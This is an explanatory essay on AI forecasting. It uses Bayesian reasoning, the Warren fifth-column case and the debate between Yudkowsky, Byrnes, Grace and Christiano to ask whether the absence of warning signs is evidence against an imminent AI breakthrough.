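# Whether the absence of visible warning signs is evidence against an imminent AI breakthrough

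## The question, and how missing evidence counts

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often rely on an argument from silence. An observer finds no sign that a major new idea is about to arrive and concludes that none is. Critics reply that big ideas have often looked decades away until shortly before somebody had them, so the lack of signs is weak evidence. Probability theory can identify what each side has to believe for its conclusion to follow, but it doesn't supply the numbers needed to settle how much weight the missing signs deserve.

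A conceptual breakthrough is a new idea that sharply increases what AI can do. One example is the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most language models have used since. Training a familiar kind of model on more data with more chips does not count as one, even when the gains are large. A breakthrough is imminent if it will come within one year, unless another short period is stated. A warning sign is an observation that is more likely if the breakthrough is imminent than if it is not. Even a dramatic event is not a warning sign if it would be just as likely with no breakthrough on the way.

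In late 2026, there are many general signs that AI is advancing fast, but specific signs of a particular breakthrough may be missing. The argument worth testing is roughly that AI is moving fast, but nothing points to idea X, so X is not close.

### What the argument leaves open

Suppose the predicted breakthrough is a way to train models on a thousandth of the data they now need. An observer can list things that would precede it, such as a small model that learns one narrow task from very few examples, and check whether any of them has appeared. The broader claim that no breakthrough is close is much harder to check, because it also covers ideas that nobody has named, and it is hard to say what signs would precede those. The broader claim is also less likely to be true before anyone looks for signs, because the chance that at least one of many possible ideas arrives this year is higher than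 the chance that any particular one does.

How much the absence of signs counts also depends on the period in question. If signs of X would appear only in the last three months before it arrives, their absence today is evidence against X arriving in the next three months, but almost no evidence about whether it will arrive later. The observer also has to decide what would count as a sign before looking, or at least avoid removing signs from the list once they occur.

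The detection probability is the chance that a given observer would see a warning sign if the breakthrough were imminent, and it varies greatly between observers. A researcher who works beside the people trying to build X would probably notice if their experiments began to succeed, while someone who follows AI through a newspaper probably would not. If neither sees any warning signs, they can reason equally well and still properly draw different conclusions.

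### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule says how a probability should change when an observation comes in. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. When the hypothesis is "the breakthrough is imminent" and the observation is silence, the ratio is

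P(silence | imminent) / P(silence | not imminent)

where the bar reads "given". A ratio of 1 leaves the forecast where it was. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more the silence counts against imminence.

A forecaster might give X a 5% chance of arriving within a year, which is odds of 1 to 19. She thinks she would have a 60% chance of seeing no warning signs if X were imminent, and a 95% chance if it were not, with false alarms making up the other 5%. The likelihood ratio for seeing no warning signs is 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63. If she sees none, multiplying her odds by 0.63 lowers her forecast to about 3.2%.

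The same calculation may be easier to follow in counts. Out of 1,000 years like this one, 50 end with the breakthrough, and 30 of those look silent beforehand. The other 950 end without it, and about 902 of those look silent. So about 932 years look silent, and 30 of them end with the breakthrough.

Now suppose her view of the field is much better, so that silence would have a probability of only 0.05 if X were imminent. The ratio drops to about 0.053 and the forecast to about 0.3%. The silence is the same in both cases, and the forecasts differ only because her chance of seeing something was different.

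These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. They show that the absence of warning signs lowers the forecast substantially only if an observer had a good chance of detecting them. With the false-alarm rate held at 0.05, a detection probability of 0.2 lowers the forecast only from 5% to 4.2%. Reducing it to a third of its starting value requires a detection probability of about 0.7.

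The final number also depends heavily on the starting point. A second forecaster who starts at 30% and accepts the same likelihoods ends at about 21%, while the first ends at 3.2% mainly because she started at 5%. They should still disagree by a wide margin, because the absence of signs multiplied both their odds by the same factor. When someone says that a breakthrough is unlikely "because there are no signs", the missing signs may have contributed very little to the low figure.

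The main positions in the debate correspond fairly well to these quantities. People who think a breakthrough could come without visible signs assign a high probability to seeing no signs if one is imminent, close to the probability of seeing none if nothing is coming. People who expect weaker versions of an advance to appear before the full one assign a low probability to seeing no signs if a breakthrough is imminent, because it should already have produced partial results. Others point to ideas the field still lacks and conclude that the goal is far off, an argument that mostly lowers the starting probability of an imminent breakthrough.

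### Why silence has to count for something

It is tempting to treat silence as no evidence at all. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, a short essay on probability, shows why this can't be right in general. Write H for the hypothesis and E for the sign. The probability of H before looking is a weighted average of the two values it might take afterwards:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

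If seeing the sign would raise the probability of H, failing to see it must lower that probability, provided both outcomes were possible. This is because the probability of H before looking is a weighted average of its probabilities after each outcome, and an average lies between the values it averages.

*Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference entry on the reasoning forum LessWrong, explains that a small chance of strong evidence in one direction has to balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other. The forecaster who started at 5%, for example, had a 6.75% chance of seeing a sign, which would have raised her estimate to about 30%, and a 93.25% chance of seeing nothing, which lowered it to 3.2%. Weighted by their chances, the two results average exactly 5%. Most of the time, she should expect to see nothing and lower her estimate a little.

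This gives a consistency test that applies to both sides. Someone who says that silence is no evidence about X has to accept that no available sign would have been evidence either. That position is coherent but strong, and anyone who holds it can't then treat a promising preprint as evidence for X. The forecaster who lowered her estimate from 5% to 0.3% because of silence has committed herself to raising it to 50% if a sign appears. If she knows she would dismiss the sign as another false alarm, she gave the silence too much weight.

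The theorem applies only to a sign and its exact complement, and the complement of "some sign" is "no sign at all". "No clear sign" is broader, because it also includes rumours and ambiguous results, which may well favour imminence slightly. An observer who counts every ambiguous result as an absence of signs will overstate the evidence against an imminent breakthrough.

### The Warren case

Yudkowsky's example of getting this backwards comes from a book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. On 21 February 1942, weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Earl Warren testified about Japanese Americans in California at a congressional hearing in San Francisco. Warren was then the state's attorney general, though Dawes and Yudkowsky both call him the governor. California had seen no sabotage and no activity by a fifth column, a hidden group working for an enemy from inside a country. Warren called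 this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" and argued that the enemy had timed the sabotage for later, as with Pearl Harbor and the invasions of France, Denmark and Norway (*California Attorney General Earl Warren*, 1942). *Some Recollections of, and Reflections on, 1942*, by Mike Masaoka, a wartime leader of the Japanese American Citizens League, also quotes Warren as saying that nobody knew when the disaster would come, "but we are approaching an invisible deadline."

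Yudkowsky answers that a fifth column might hold back, but sabotage is even less likely if no fifth column exists. So the absence of sabotage made a fifth column less likely. Warren's precedents are reasons to think a real conspiracy would stay quiet, which moves the likelihood ratio up towards 1. They can't move it past 1 as long as the alternative is that there are no saboteurs, so they don't repair his argument.

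Warren's reading would be valid if he was already almost certain that saboteurs existed, an assumption that a reader's comment under the essay comes close to stating. The comment separates three possibilities: no saboteurs, saboteurs acting without coordination, and a disciplined organisation able to choose its moment. If their starting probabilities are 2%, 49% and 49%, and the chances of a quiet winter under each are 100%, 30% and 90%, then a quiet winter raises the probability of a disciplined organisation from 49% to about 73%, because uncoordinated saboteurs would probably have done something by then.

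So the quiet can be ominous for someone who has all but ruled out the innocent explanation beforehand. Even then, the probability of "none" rises from 2% to a little over 3%, and the total probability of any saboteurs falls, though the worst kind makes up a larger share of it. Warren would have needed grounds other than the silence for starting at 98%. He would also have had to accept that a burnt warehouse in January 1942 would have been evidence against a disciplined fifth column, and it is hard to imagine anyone at the hearing taking it that way.

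People reason the same way about AI when they treat a laboratory's silence as proof that it is close to a result. Silence is evidence of this only if laboratories close to a result go quiet more often than laboratories with nothing to show. Secrecy might make this true in some cases, but without a reason of that kind, people who draw this conclusion repeat Warren's mistake.

### When silence is good evidence

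Bayes' rule says that silence usually counts. Philosophers have worked on the harder question of when it counts enough to rely on.

Elliott Sober addressed the question with the same probabilistic tools in a 2009 paper, which Pedersen and Kallestrup recommend in *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (2013). Sober compares how probable the missing observation is under each rival hypothesis, and asks separately whether the absence is evidence and how strong it is. A search for lost keys shows why the second question matters. Suppose the keys are equally likely to be in a bag or somewhere else. A glance into the bag would reveal them one time in five if they were there, so a glance that finds nothing lowers the chance that they are in the bag only from 50% to 44%. Emptying the bag onto a table would reveal them 99 times in 100, so finding nothing that way would lower the chance from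 50% to 1%.

Sober's main example is fossils. If two living species share an ancestor, some intermediate form should once have existed, and finding its fossil would support shared ancestry. Suppose an intermediate certainly existed if the ancestry is shared, and had a 20% chance of existing if it is not. If palaeontologists would find only 5% of such forms, a find favours shared ancestry by 5 to 1, while the lack of a find has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.99, or 0.96, which is almost no evidence against it. If they would find 90%, a find still favours shared ancestry by 5 to 1, but the lack of one has a ratio of about 0.12. The quality of the search therefore largely determines how strongly a failure to find the fossil counts against shared ancestry, but doesn't affect how strongly a find supports it.

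Yudkowsky makes the related point that a gap in the fossil record means little when many strong finds already support the theory, whereas a complete lack of positive evidence is a reason to worry. AI in 2026 falls between these two cases. There is strong positive evidence, but it is general. It supports the claim that the field is advancing fast and may raise the starting probability for X, but none of it is a specific sign of X.

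Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, disputes that probabilities are the right measure, because palaeoscientists argue from missing evidence even when they didn't much expect to find any. Brewer considers these arguments warranted because they help researchers investigate related hypotheses, such as why the evidence might be missing. This is a good account of how missing evidence is useful in research, and it applies to AI too, since asking why we have seen no warning signs is a productive way to examine a forecast. It is less useful for estimating a probability, because the absence of evidence that was never likely to turn up still shouldn't change the estimate much.

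Stephen Wykstra's requirement comes from the philosophy of religion. William Rowe had argued that some suffering serves no good purpose that anyone can see, and so probably serves none. Wykstra replied that the step from "we see none" to "there is none" is reasonable only if we could expect to see the purpose if it existed. He called this condition CORNEA, for Condition of Reasonable Epistemic Access. For example, someone who looks into a kitchen from the doorway and sees neither a dog nor ants can conclude that there is no dog, but not that there are no ants.

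Wykstra's requirement is a threshold, and the forecaster who had a 0.6 chance of seeing nothing even if X were imminent doesn't meet it. She therefore may not say "it looks as though nothing is coming". Bayes' rule adjusts probabilities by degrees, so it still lowers her estimate that X is imminent from 5% to 3.2%. The two results are compatible because the silence shifts her estimate slightly but is far too weak to justify the conclusion by itself.

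McBrayer, in *Cornea and Inductive Evidence* (2009), argues that Wykstra's condition is too strict, because it demands evidence that would have been different had the conclusion been false, and much ordinary inductive evidence doesn't meet that demand. A person who has posted a hundred letters, all of which arrived, has good reason to expect the next to arrive, and would have the same reason even if the next one were about to get lost. Wykstra and Perrine, in *Foundations of skeptical theism*, defend the condition against McBrayer's chief counterexample and distinguish it from a deeper principle that they call CORE. McBrayer's objection is useful for forecasting because it identifies a separate kind of argument. "Breakthroughs of this size are rare, so one is unlikely this year" resembles the case of the letters. It relies on a track record and can be good evidence whether or not anyone could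 see a breakthrough coming, so it belongs in the starting probability of 5%. Wykstra's condition applies to the further step of lowering that probability because no warning signs have been seen this year.

Sanford Goldberg's *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011) examines the inference in its title, which relies on the people and institutions that carry news. Pedersen and Kallestrup list five conditions that Goldberg sets for this inference. A source must cover the subject, and its coverage must be reliable. Enough time must have passed for the source to discover and report the news. The source must have stayed silent, and the hearer must be someone a report would have reached.

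In an essay for the Illinois Times, Goldberg applies the idea to everyday cases. A person who has heard nothing about the Eiffel Tower collapsing can be confident it still stands, and a fan who has heard nothing about a star player leaving the team can reasonably assume the player is still there. Goldberg also describes telling a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen a great deal over two decades. The friend denied it, saying he would have heard, but he hadn't heard because the change had attracted relatively little coverage.

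Applied to AI, the conditions separate two claims. "If someone had already achieved X and released it, I would have heard" is close to the Eiffel Tower case, at least for an idea with large effects. "If someone were about to achieve X, I would have heard" is much closer to the poverty case. Before X arrives, there is nothing to report except precursors, the weaker or partial versions that may come first, and these are technical results that interest few people. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, defends a version of Goldberg's inference but says that it fails for changes in expert opinion that are too small or too esoteric for the media to report quickly. One of Levy's examples is a video claiming that the expected warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide runs from 2.45 to 3.98 degrees Celsius, when the accepted range is 2.5 to 4. The lack of news coverage gives a viewer no reason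 to dismiss the claim, because no newspaper would have hurried to cover such a small revision. The media might also be slow to report a preprint showing that a small model had learned one odd task from a thousandth of the usual data.

Levy adds that a person can wrongly believe the conditions hold, and that their own reasoning may not reveal the error. Goldberg's friend presumably felt as sure about poverty as anyone feels about the Eiffel Tower. An observer who sees no sign of an imminent breakthrough faces a similar problem, and thinking harder about the lack of signs won't help much. The observer needs outside evidence about whether warning signs would reach them, such as whether earlier breakthroughs gave warning and whether it reached people in the observer's position.

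## The view that a breakthrough could come without visible signs

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of the view that missing evidence counts for very little in AI, although his own 2007 essay explains why it has to count for something. His 2017 "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" responds to people who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was so distant that research on making it safe could wait. AGI is an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who plans to wait must expect some later event to make it clear that the work should begin, and he thought no such event would occur. He didn't claim to know that AGI was near.

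### Why the goal looks the same at two years and at fifty

Yudkowsky argues that someone who forecasts a breakthrough in "fifty years" has usually chosen a large number because she can't see how anyone could solve the problem, rather than by working out a schedule. But not seeing how to solve a problem feels the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two. He cites the Wright brothers and the physicists Rutherford and Fermi, who thought their goals remote or impossible in the decade before someone achieved them.

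Suppose a typical researcher has a 95% chance of feeling stuck in the year before a breakthrough and a 99% chance in any other year. The likelihood ratio for her feeling stuck is then 0.96, which lowers a 5% forecast of a breakthrough in the next year to 4.8%.

How much a researcher's admission that she feels stuck should lower the forecast depends on her position in the field. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the most knowledgeable people know, while most experts have roughly average knowledge. Yudkowsky grants that people inside the leading project see a breakthrough coming in the last few months. If such a person had only a 20% chance of feeling stuck in the final year, the same admission from that person would lower the forecast from 5% to about 1%. This part of the argument holds up well, provided that the leading project's knowledge doesn't spread quickly to everyone else.

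A reader of the essay compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, the expected number of rolls still needed is 20. If each roll stands for a year, the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that the event happens given that it hasn't happened yet, stays at 5%. Each year until the breakthrough happens, a forecaster can correctly say that it is 20 years away on average and has a 23% chance of arriving within five years. It is a mistake to read the 20-year average as a guarantee that the breakthrough won't come sooner. The analogy is limited because research builds on earlier work, while each roll is independent of the ones before it. If the hazard rate rises as researchers solve parts of the problem, a forecaster who can see that progress should expect the breakthrough sooner.

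Yudkowsky also discusses the reasons that heads of AI laboratories gave in 2017 for thinking AGI was decades away. They didn't know how to build it with present methods, they found even present results exhausting to produce, and they saw every day how stupid their systems were. Yudkowsky responds to the second reason by pointing out that tools improve. He asked on Twitter how long it had taken for everything the field could do with neural networks to become a week's work for one graduate student, and the most common answer was five years. Laboratories pay people to do what is not yet easy, so work at the frontier will feel hard until AGI is built.

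Better software and chips let a researcher test more ideas in a week, so the point about tools is a good reply to the objection that a breakthrough would take enormous effort. It is a poor reply to the objection that a conceptual breakthrough is still missing, because tools don't supply the idea.

### The question that silenced a panel

At a conference where most of a panel of well-known AI researchers had agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two panellists answered tentatively. One named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named Winograd schemas, puzzles that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs then got 50 to 60% of them right, and the panellist doubted that they would reach 80 or 90%. A few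 months later there was an unexpected breakthrough on the schemas, but it fell short of 80%. When Yudkowsky wrote, the prediction still held and had about a year left to run.

Yudkowsky cared more about the pause. He reasoned that anyone who understands AI progress well enough to rule out some achievements for the next ten years should be able to readily name lesser ones that won't happen in the next two. He concluded that most confident claims that AGI is far off aren't based on any model of AI progress.

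Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who endorsed the essay's central point, thought this inference unfair. In "Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models" (2017) he noted that the panellists had to find the least impressive feat in a huge set of possible ones, which takes time even with a perfect model. They also had to guess whether "very confident" meant 90% or 99%. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the room and might have set his staff to work on whatever they named. Panellists would look foolish if a feat they had called impossible was then achieved, and would gain almost nothing from a good answer, so even a careful forecaster would have hesitated.

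Mowshowitz is right about this. Yudkowsky was himself arguing from silence when he heard no predictions and inferred that there were no models behind the forecasts. The panellists were likely to stay silent whether or not they had models, so their silence was weak evidence that they had none.

Mowshowitz also denied that a long-term forecast has to be based on short-term ones. Someone could believe that present methods will never lead to AGI, however far people develop them, and have no opinion about next year's results. Commenters compared this to predicting the climate without being able to predict the weather. The position is coherent, but it requires a separate reason to believe that present methods can't lead to AGI.

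Yudkowsky also cited a 2017 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers as evidence that experts lacked models. Those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance of this within 44 years. Those asked a very similar question, when all occupations would be fully automatable, gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Readers pointed out that the second group had first answered questions about several particular occupations, and a wish to be consistent may have pushed their final answer later. Either way, a forecast that changes by 77 years with the wording or order of the questions is unreliable.

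### Signs that people can explain away

Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires, so the impressive tasks that machines master first tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. Some people once thought that building a computer chess champion would require real progress towards AGI. But IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with techniques that were hard to apply to anything else, so observers mostly learned that chess was easier than they had thought.

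The design of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, looked fairly general to Yudkowsky, and he concluded from its success that existing methods would go further than he had expected. He accepted that others could say that Go, too, had merely turned out to be easy. Nobody could check who was right, because there is only one history in which to observe how soon AGI follows a computer Go champion.

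Yudkowsky's essay makes two claims that readers often merge. The first is that signs will appear, but each will have an innocent explanation that a sensible person could prefer. The second concerns what he calls a "fire alarm", a signal that makes it common knowledge that acting is acceptable, so that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. He predicts that nothing short of a working AGI will do this.

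The strength of evidence doesn't depend on how many people know about it. A researcher with an unpublished result may have strong evidence that nobody else knows about. When an office fire alarm sounds, everyone learns at once that leaving is acceptable, but Yudkowsky considers the alarm weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door.

Of the claims in Yudkowsky's essay, only the one about evidence affects how the absence of signs should change a forecast, and it is more modest than the essay's title suggests. If a sign is three times as likely when a breakthrough is imminent, seeing it should raise a forecast from 5% to about 14%, even if people argue about the sign for months. Not seeing it should therefore lower the forecast somewhat. Yudkowsky gives substantial probability to a project that shows the outside world little until it succeeds, as with the atomic bomb, but he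 presents this as one possibility among several.

He also listed what would convince leading researchers that AGI was close, judging by their own articles. One item was an AI that seemed smart in conversation, which he took to mean that AGI had already arrived. That was a mistake, because fluent conversation came well before AGI. Systems capable of it have been in wide use since late 2022, and people still argue about how far away AGI is. This supports his claim about common knowledge, since even talking machines didn't produce agreement.

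### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's account of fire alarms draws on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They piped smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. According to the technology site Gizmodo, 75% of the students who sat alone reported the smoke, and did so within about two minutes. Only 10% reported it when they sat with two actors who pretended that nothing was happening.

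Latané and Darley also put students together in groups of three, with no actors. If each student had been as likely to report the smoke as students who were alone, at least one person would have reported it in 98% of the groups. Somebody reported it in only three of the eight groups. Of the 24 students, one had reported it within four minutes and a total of three had by the end, although the smoke had become thick enough to make people cough. The groups that didn't report the smoke came up with other explanations for it, such as a leak in the air conditioning. Yudkowsky thinks each student was trying not to look frightened while checking the others, who looked calm for the same reason.

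These students had seen the smoke, so the experiment tested how people respond to a sign rather than whether they detect it. It still matters to the argument from silence, because most people who follow AI do so by watching other people. Suppose someone outside the door puts the chance of smoke at 50% and knows that nobody reports smoke when there is none. If one student is inside and says nothing, the chance falls to 20%. If three are inside and say nothing, it falls only to about 38%, since five groups out of eight stayed quiet in real smoke. The silence of three people is weaker evidence than the silence of one because they take their cue from each other. Eight groups are too few for a precise figure, but calm across a large research community may likewise be weaker evidence for an outsider than the community's size suggests.

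The effect is weaker when danger is obvious. Philpot and colleagues (2019) examined more than 200 surveillance recordings of public conflicts and found that at least one bystander stepped in in over 90% of them. A street fight is easier to recognise than an important preprint, though, so the smoke experiment is probably the closer comparison for AI.

Grace (2021), who studies AI forecasting at the research group AI Impacts, agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but disputes the conclusion he draws from the smoke experiment. She points out that real fire alarms don't reliably get groups to leave. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, an alarm rings as well, and the person surrounded by actors still stays. In another film, people who hear only an alarm wait for somebody to tell them what to do. Grace thinks alarms help in several ways, such as waking people up, giving a cautious person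 something objective to point to, and carrying the authority of whoever runs the building. Most of these effects are a matter of degree and don't require common knowledge.

The film shows that an alarm can fail to make someone leave when their companions are actors told to stay. This is weak evidence of how three ordinary students would behave. Grace makes a better argument: people became concerned about the ozone layer and genetic engineering without any single moment that made concern respectable. Evidence built up, discussion escalated, and a few people risked embarrassment by speaking early.

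Grace expects the same with AI, whereas Yudkowsky expects the state of knowledge to stay roughly as it is until very near the end. Grace has the better case here. If evidence of a coming advance normally builds up, its failure to build up around a particular idea is some evidence that the idea won't produce a breakthrough soon. The absence of warning signs is therefore stronger evidence on her account than on his, although she was writing about how people respond to risks and doesn't estimate how much stronger.

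### A learning method that would leave few precursors

Yudkowsky's argument is mostly about what observers fail to understand. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a reason why even a well-informed observer might have little to see. He doesn't think large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will ever become superintelligent. By superintelligent, he means able to work things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. He expects superintelligence to come from a different learning method.

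Byrnes's evidence that such a method exists is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He describes it as more or less one learning algorithm, running on about 100 million similar units. Humans have only about 25,000 genes, which must also specify the rest of the body, so he infers that the design must be fairly simple. Humans invented farming, science and rockets with this same design, unmodified. Nobody knows how it works, and simulations of the rival theories have no practical use. Byrnes concludes that a powerful and relatively simple idea remains to be found.

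Byrnes expects few precursors because a brain-like system would acquire its abilities differently from a language model. A language model imitates a vast amount of human text, so it becomes useful early, and its developers can sell a long series of imperfect versions. A brain-like system would have to build up its understanding from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did with board games by playing against itself. Most of the research would go into getting it to do anything impressive at all. After that, he expects it to take only 0 to 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence. He compares this with *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, in which the same step takes millions of person-years.

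The success of language models would also make early versions of a new method easier to overlook. A new method attracts attention and money when it does something existing systems can't, and existing systems can do a great deal. Byrnes thinks that until the method reaches that point, it would resemble probabilistic programming, a branch of AI that has a few niche uses and some enthusiasts but is ignored by most people. He also expects it to need very little computing power, perhaps a single gaming graphics card for training, so nobody would have to build a data centre or raise billions of dollars first.

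Papers about the method might be public before the breakthrough, but for most readers they wouldn't be a warning sign. Researchers publish papers about small experimental systems every year, and most lead nowhere. Such a paper would be hardly more likely in the year before the breakthrough than in any other year.

Byrnes concedes that it is "rather rare" for a very profitable technology to make a sudden leap that could have come many years earlier. His counterexamples are a redesigned baseball bat, wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The bat and the suitcase show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, but neither greatly expanded what people could do. Only the chain reaction looks much like the event he predicts. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved when he wrote, despite the money and fame on offer for a proof.

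Byrnes relies mainly on the cortex, which is good evidence that a different and in some ways better learning method is possible, but weaker evidence about the order in which people will discover the method's parts. One commenter suggested why that order might leave few precursors. Inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but someone copying a modern engine piece by piece might have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Researchers copying the brain could be in the same position, but he hasn't shown that this is likely.

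Byrnes's own forecast is less alarming than his argument might suggest. He thinks the new method is "probably" 5 to 25 years away, and he doubts that anyone will get there in under five because of where researchers are now and how fast they have been moving. This is a reasonable inference from missing signs, made by someone who follows this kind of research closely. It means Byrnes thinks a specialist can learn something from the absence of progress, even if someone who only reads the news can't.

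How much the absence of signs lowers a forecast also depends on the length of the final stretch, from when the method looks clearly relevant to AGI to superintelligence. Byrnes expects this stretch to last between zero and two years. Suppose every length in that range is equally likely, superintelligence is equally likely to arrive at any time in the coming year, and an observer would notice as soon as the method became clearly relevant. The observer would then see nothing today in only a quarter of the cases where superintelligence arrives within the year. Seeing nothing would lower a 5% forecast of arrival within the year to about 1.3%. If the range were zero to one month instead, seeing nothing would lower the forecast only to 4.8%.

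So on Byrnes's argument, the absence of visible signs is nearly useless as evidence only towards the short end of his own range, or if the developers keep their work secret. He does think a single training run might cross the whole gap within a week. He also expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone has deployed the method, which would make the breakthrough harder for outsiders to notice.

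Byrnes expected language models to help find the new method only in the way that ordinary research software does. By late 2026 they were doing much more research than that, so the search may go faster than he assumed. But, as he says, the size of the final gap doesn't depend on who finds the idea. He doesn't deny that a brain-like system would work badly before it worked well, but he thinks no one would be impressed by it until the work was nearly finished.

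### Holding the view to the rules of evidence

Sarah Constantin, who was working on applications of AI when the essay appeared, replied to Yudkowsky in a comment. She agreed that a secret laboratory might be far ahead of the published research, but said this is always technically possible and absence of evidence is still weak evidence of absence. She added that when she read new papers from the leading conferences, she was surprised by how much AI could do about as often as by how little. She wouldn't expect that even split if secret research were far ahead of published research, unless the people hiding it were unusually strategic.

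Her general point is correct, and Yudkowsky has to accept it given what he argued in his 2007 essay. Her test is less convincing. If a laboratory published its routine work but held back one important result, her experience of conference papers would hardly change. The test also can't detect an idea that nobody has had yet. It is evidence against a broad hidden lead, but not against a single new idea.

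In his essay, Mowshowitz described views on which impressive results barely change the expected date of AGI. A commenter objected that someone who expects AGI later when AI disappoints, but never sooner when it succeeds, violates conservation of expected evidence. Someone who changes the date in neither case has a view that no result could count against. The commenter also distrusted the habit of answering every achievement with "that problem must have been easier than we thought", because that answer fits any achievement.

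The commenter was criticising people who think AGI is distant, but the objection applies equally to anyone who thinks no sign can show that it is close. Someone who never changes their estimate in either direction doesn't strictly break the rule, but it is very hard to believe that no result would be informative.

When someone achieves a feat that a forecaster was watching for, it can become more likely both that the feat was easy and that a breakthrough is near. Suppose she gives a breakthrough a 5% chance of arriving this year, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the feat has a shortcut. If there is a shortcut, someone has a 50% chance of achieving the feat this year, whether or not a breakthrough is imminent. If there is no shortcut, the chance is 50% if a breakthrough is imminent and 1% if it isn't. Seeing the feat achieved should then raise her estimate that there was a shortcut from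 20% to about 78%, and her estimate of a breakthrough this year from 5% to about 20%.

If the feat happens, her probability that there was a shortcut rises from 20% to 78%, so she should think the task was probably easier than it looked. But her probability that the breakthrough is imminent also rises, from 5% to about 20%. If the feat doesn't happen, that probability falls to 2.9%.

She can then look at how the feat was done. Her forecast returns to 5% if the method is a shortcut and rises to about 72% if it is general. Yudkowsky reasoned similarly when he largely discounted Deep Blue and took AlphaGo more seriously. It is legitimate to conclude that a task was easy after inspecting the method, as long as the inspection could have shown that it wasn't. People who call a task easy before inspecting the method deserve the commenter's criticism.

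A related problem is expecting every surprise to point the same way. *Understanding Eliezer’s “Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction”* discusses a later remark by Yudkowsky that, as he learned more about a subject, he realised he should have predicted which way almost any new fact would move him. The post's author suspected that this broke the same rule. The remark makes sense as a description of a mistake, because someone who can predict the direction of her next revision should make it now. A forecaster who expects each year's results to bring AGI closer than she had thought should shorten her forecast today.

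Yudkowsky says that we will probably "occupy our present epistemic state until very near the end." This is much easier to defend if he meant that no result will settle the date. If he meant that nothing before then will be informative, it is too strong, because he reports that AlphaGo significantly changed his own views. On the first reading, a typical observer who sees no sign of a breakthrough should lower her forecast only slightly, and she has no reason to raise it. If she began at 5% and accepts the rest of his argument, she should still be close to 5%.

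## The view that weaker versions would come first

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that merely very powerful AI will arrive some years before incredibly powerful AI. If he is right, the absence of any weaker version of an advance is good evidence that the full version isn't about to arrive.

### Why a worse version should come first

Christiano points out that a worse version of almost anything is easier to build than a good one. He adds that many people are trying to build powerful AI and would already find a somewhat worse one very valuable. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train one able to transform the economy. That weaker system would have earned its owner enormous profits for six months, so somebody would almost certainly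 have built it. People would then be using and paying for it, so it would be hard to miss.

A forecaster can use this argument to estimate her chance of seeing a warning sign. Suppose that if X is less than a year away, there is a 90% chance that a weaker version already exists, a 90% chance that it is useful if it exists, and a 90% chance that she hears about it if it is useful. She then has about a 73% chance of seeing a sign. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, seeing none lowers her forecast that X is less than a year away from 5% to about 1.5%. But if a weaker version has only a 30% chance of being useful, seeing none lowers the forecast only to 4%. Christiano's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how likely weaker versions are to be useful.

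### The output test

Christiano also proposed a test of whether takeoff is gradual. He predicted that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. World output now takes roughly 25 years to double, growing at just under 3% a year.

AI Impacts looked for past exceptions to the same pattern, times when output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found only two likely exceptions, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and the other probably between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of output that long ago are very rough, but the pattern has held ever since.

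Gradual progress can still fail the test if it is fast enough. A reply to the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* treats AI as a perfect substitute for people, so that world output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to 100% of human output, which doubled the total, so this scenario just passes the test.

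If AI output grew tenfold every year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was an eighth of human output. Total output would have grown by only about a quarter in the previous four years, so the world would fail the test. Yet a year before that doubling began, AI would have been producing over 1% of world output, worth more than a trillion dollars. That would have been a clear sign even though the world failed the test, so normal economic growth is weak evidence that a takeoff is far off.

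### What the steam engine shows

The steam engine is a good example of Christiano's pattern. Thomas Savery patented a steam-driven pump in 1698, and Thomas Newcomen had a more practical engine draining a mine by 1712. In 1769, James Watt patented a design that used much less coal, and in 1804, Richard Trevithick ran a steam locomotive on rails. The early engines wasted most of their fuel and were far too heavy to move themselves, but they were worth running at coal mines, where fuel was cheap.

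Someone in 1690 who knew of no working steam engine could have been almost certain that no steam locomotive would run the next year. But someone who saw Newcomen's engine in 1712 would have been wrong to expect a locomotive soon, because the first one ran 92 years later.

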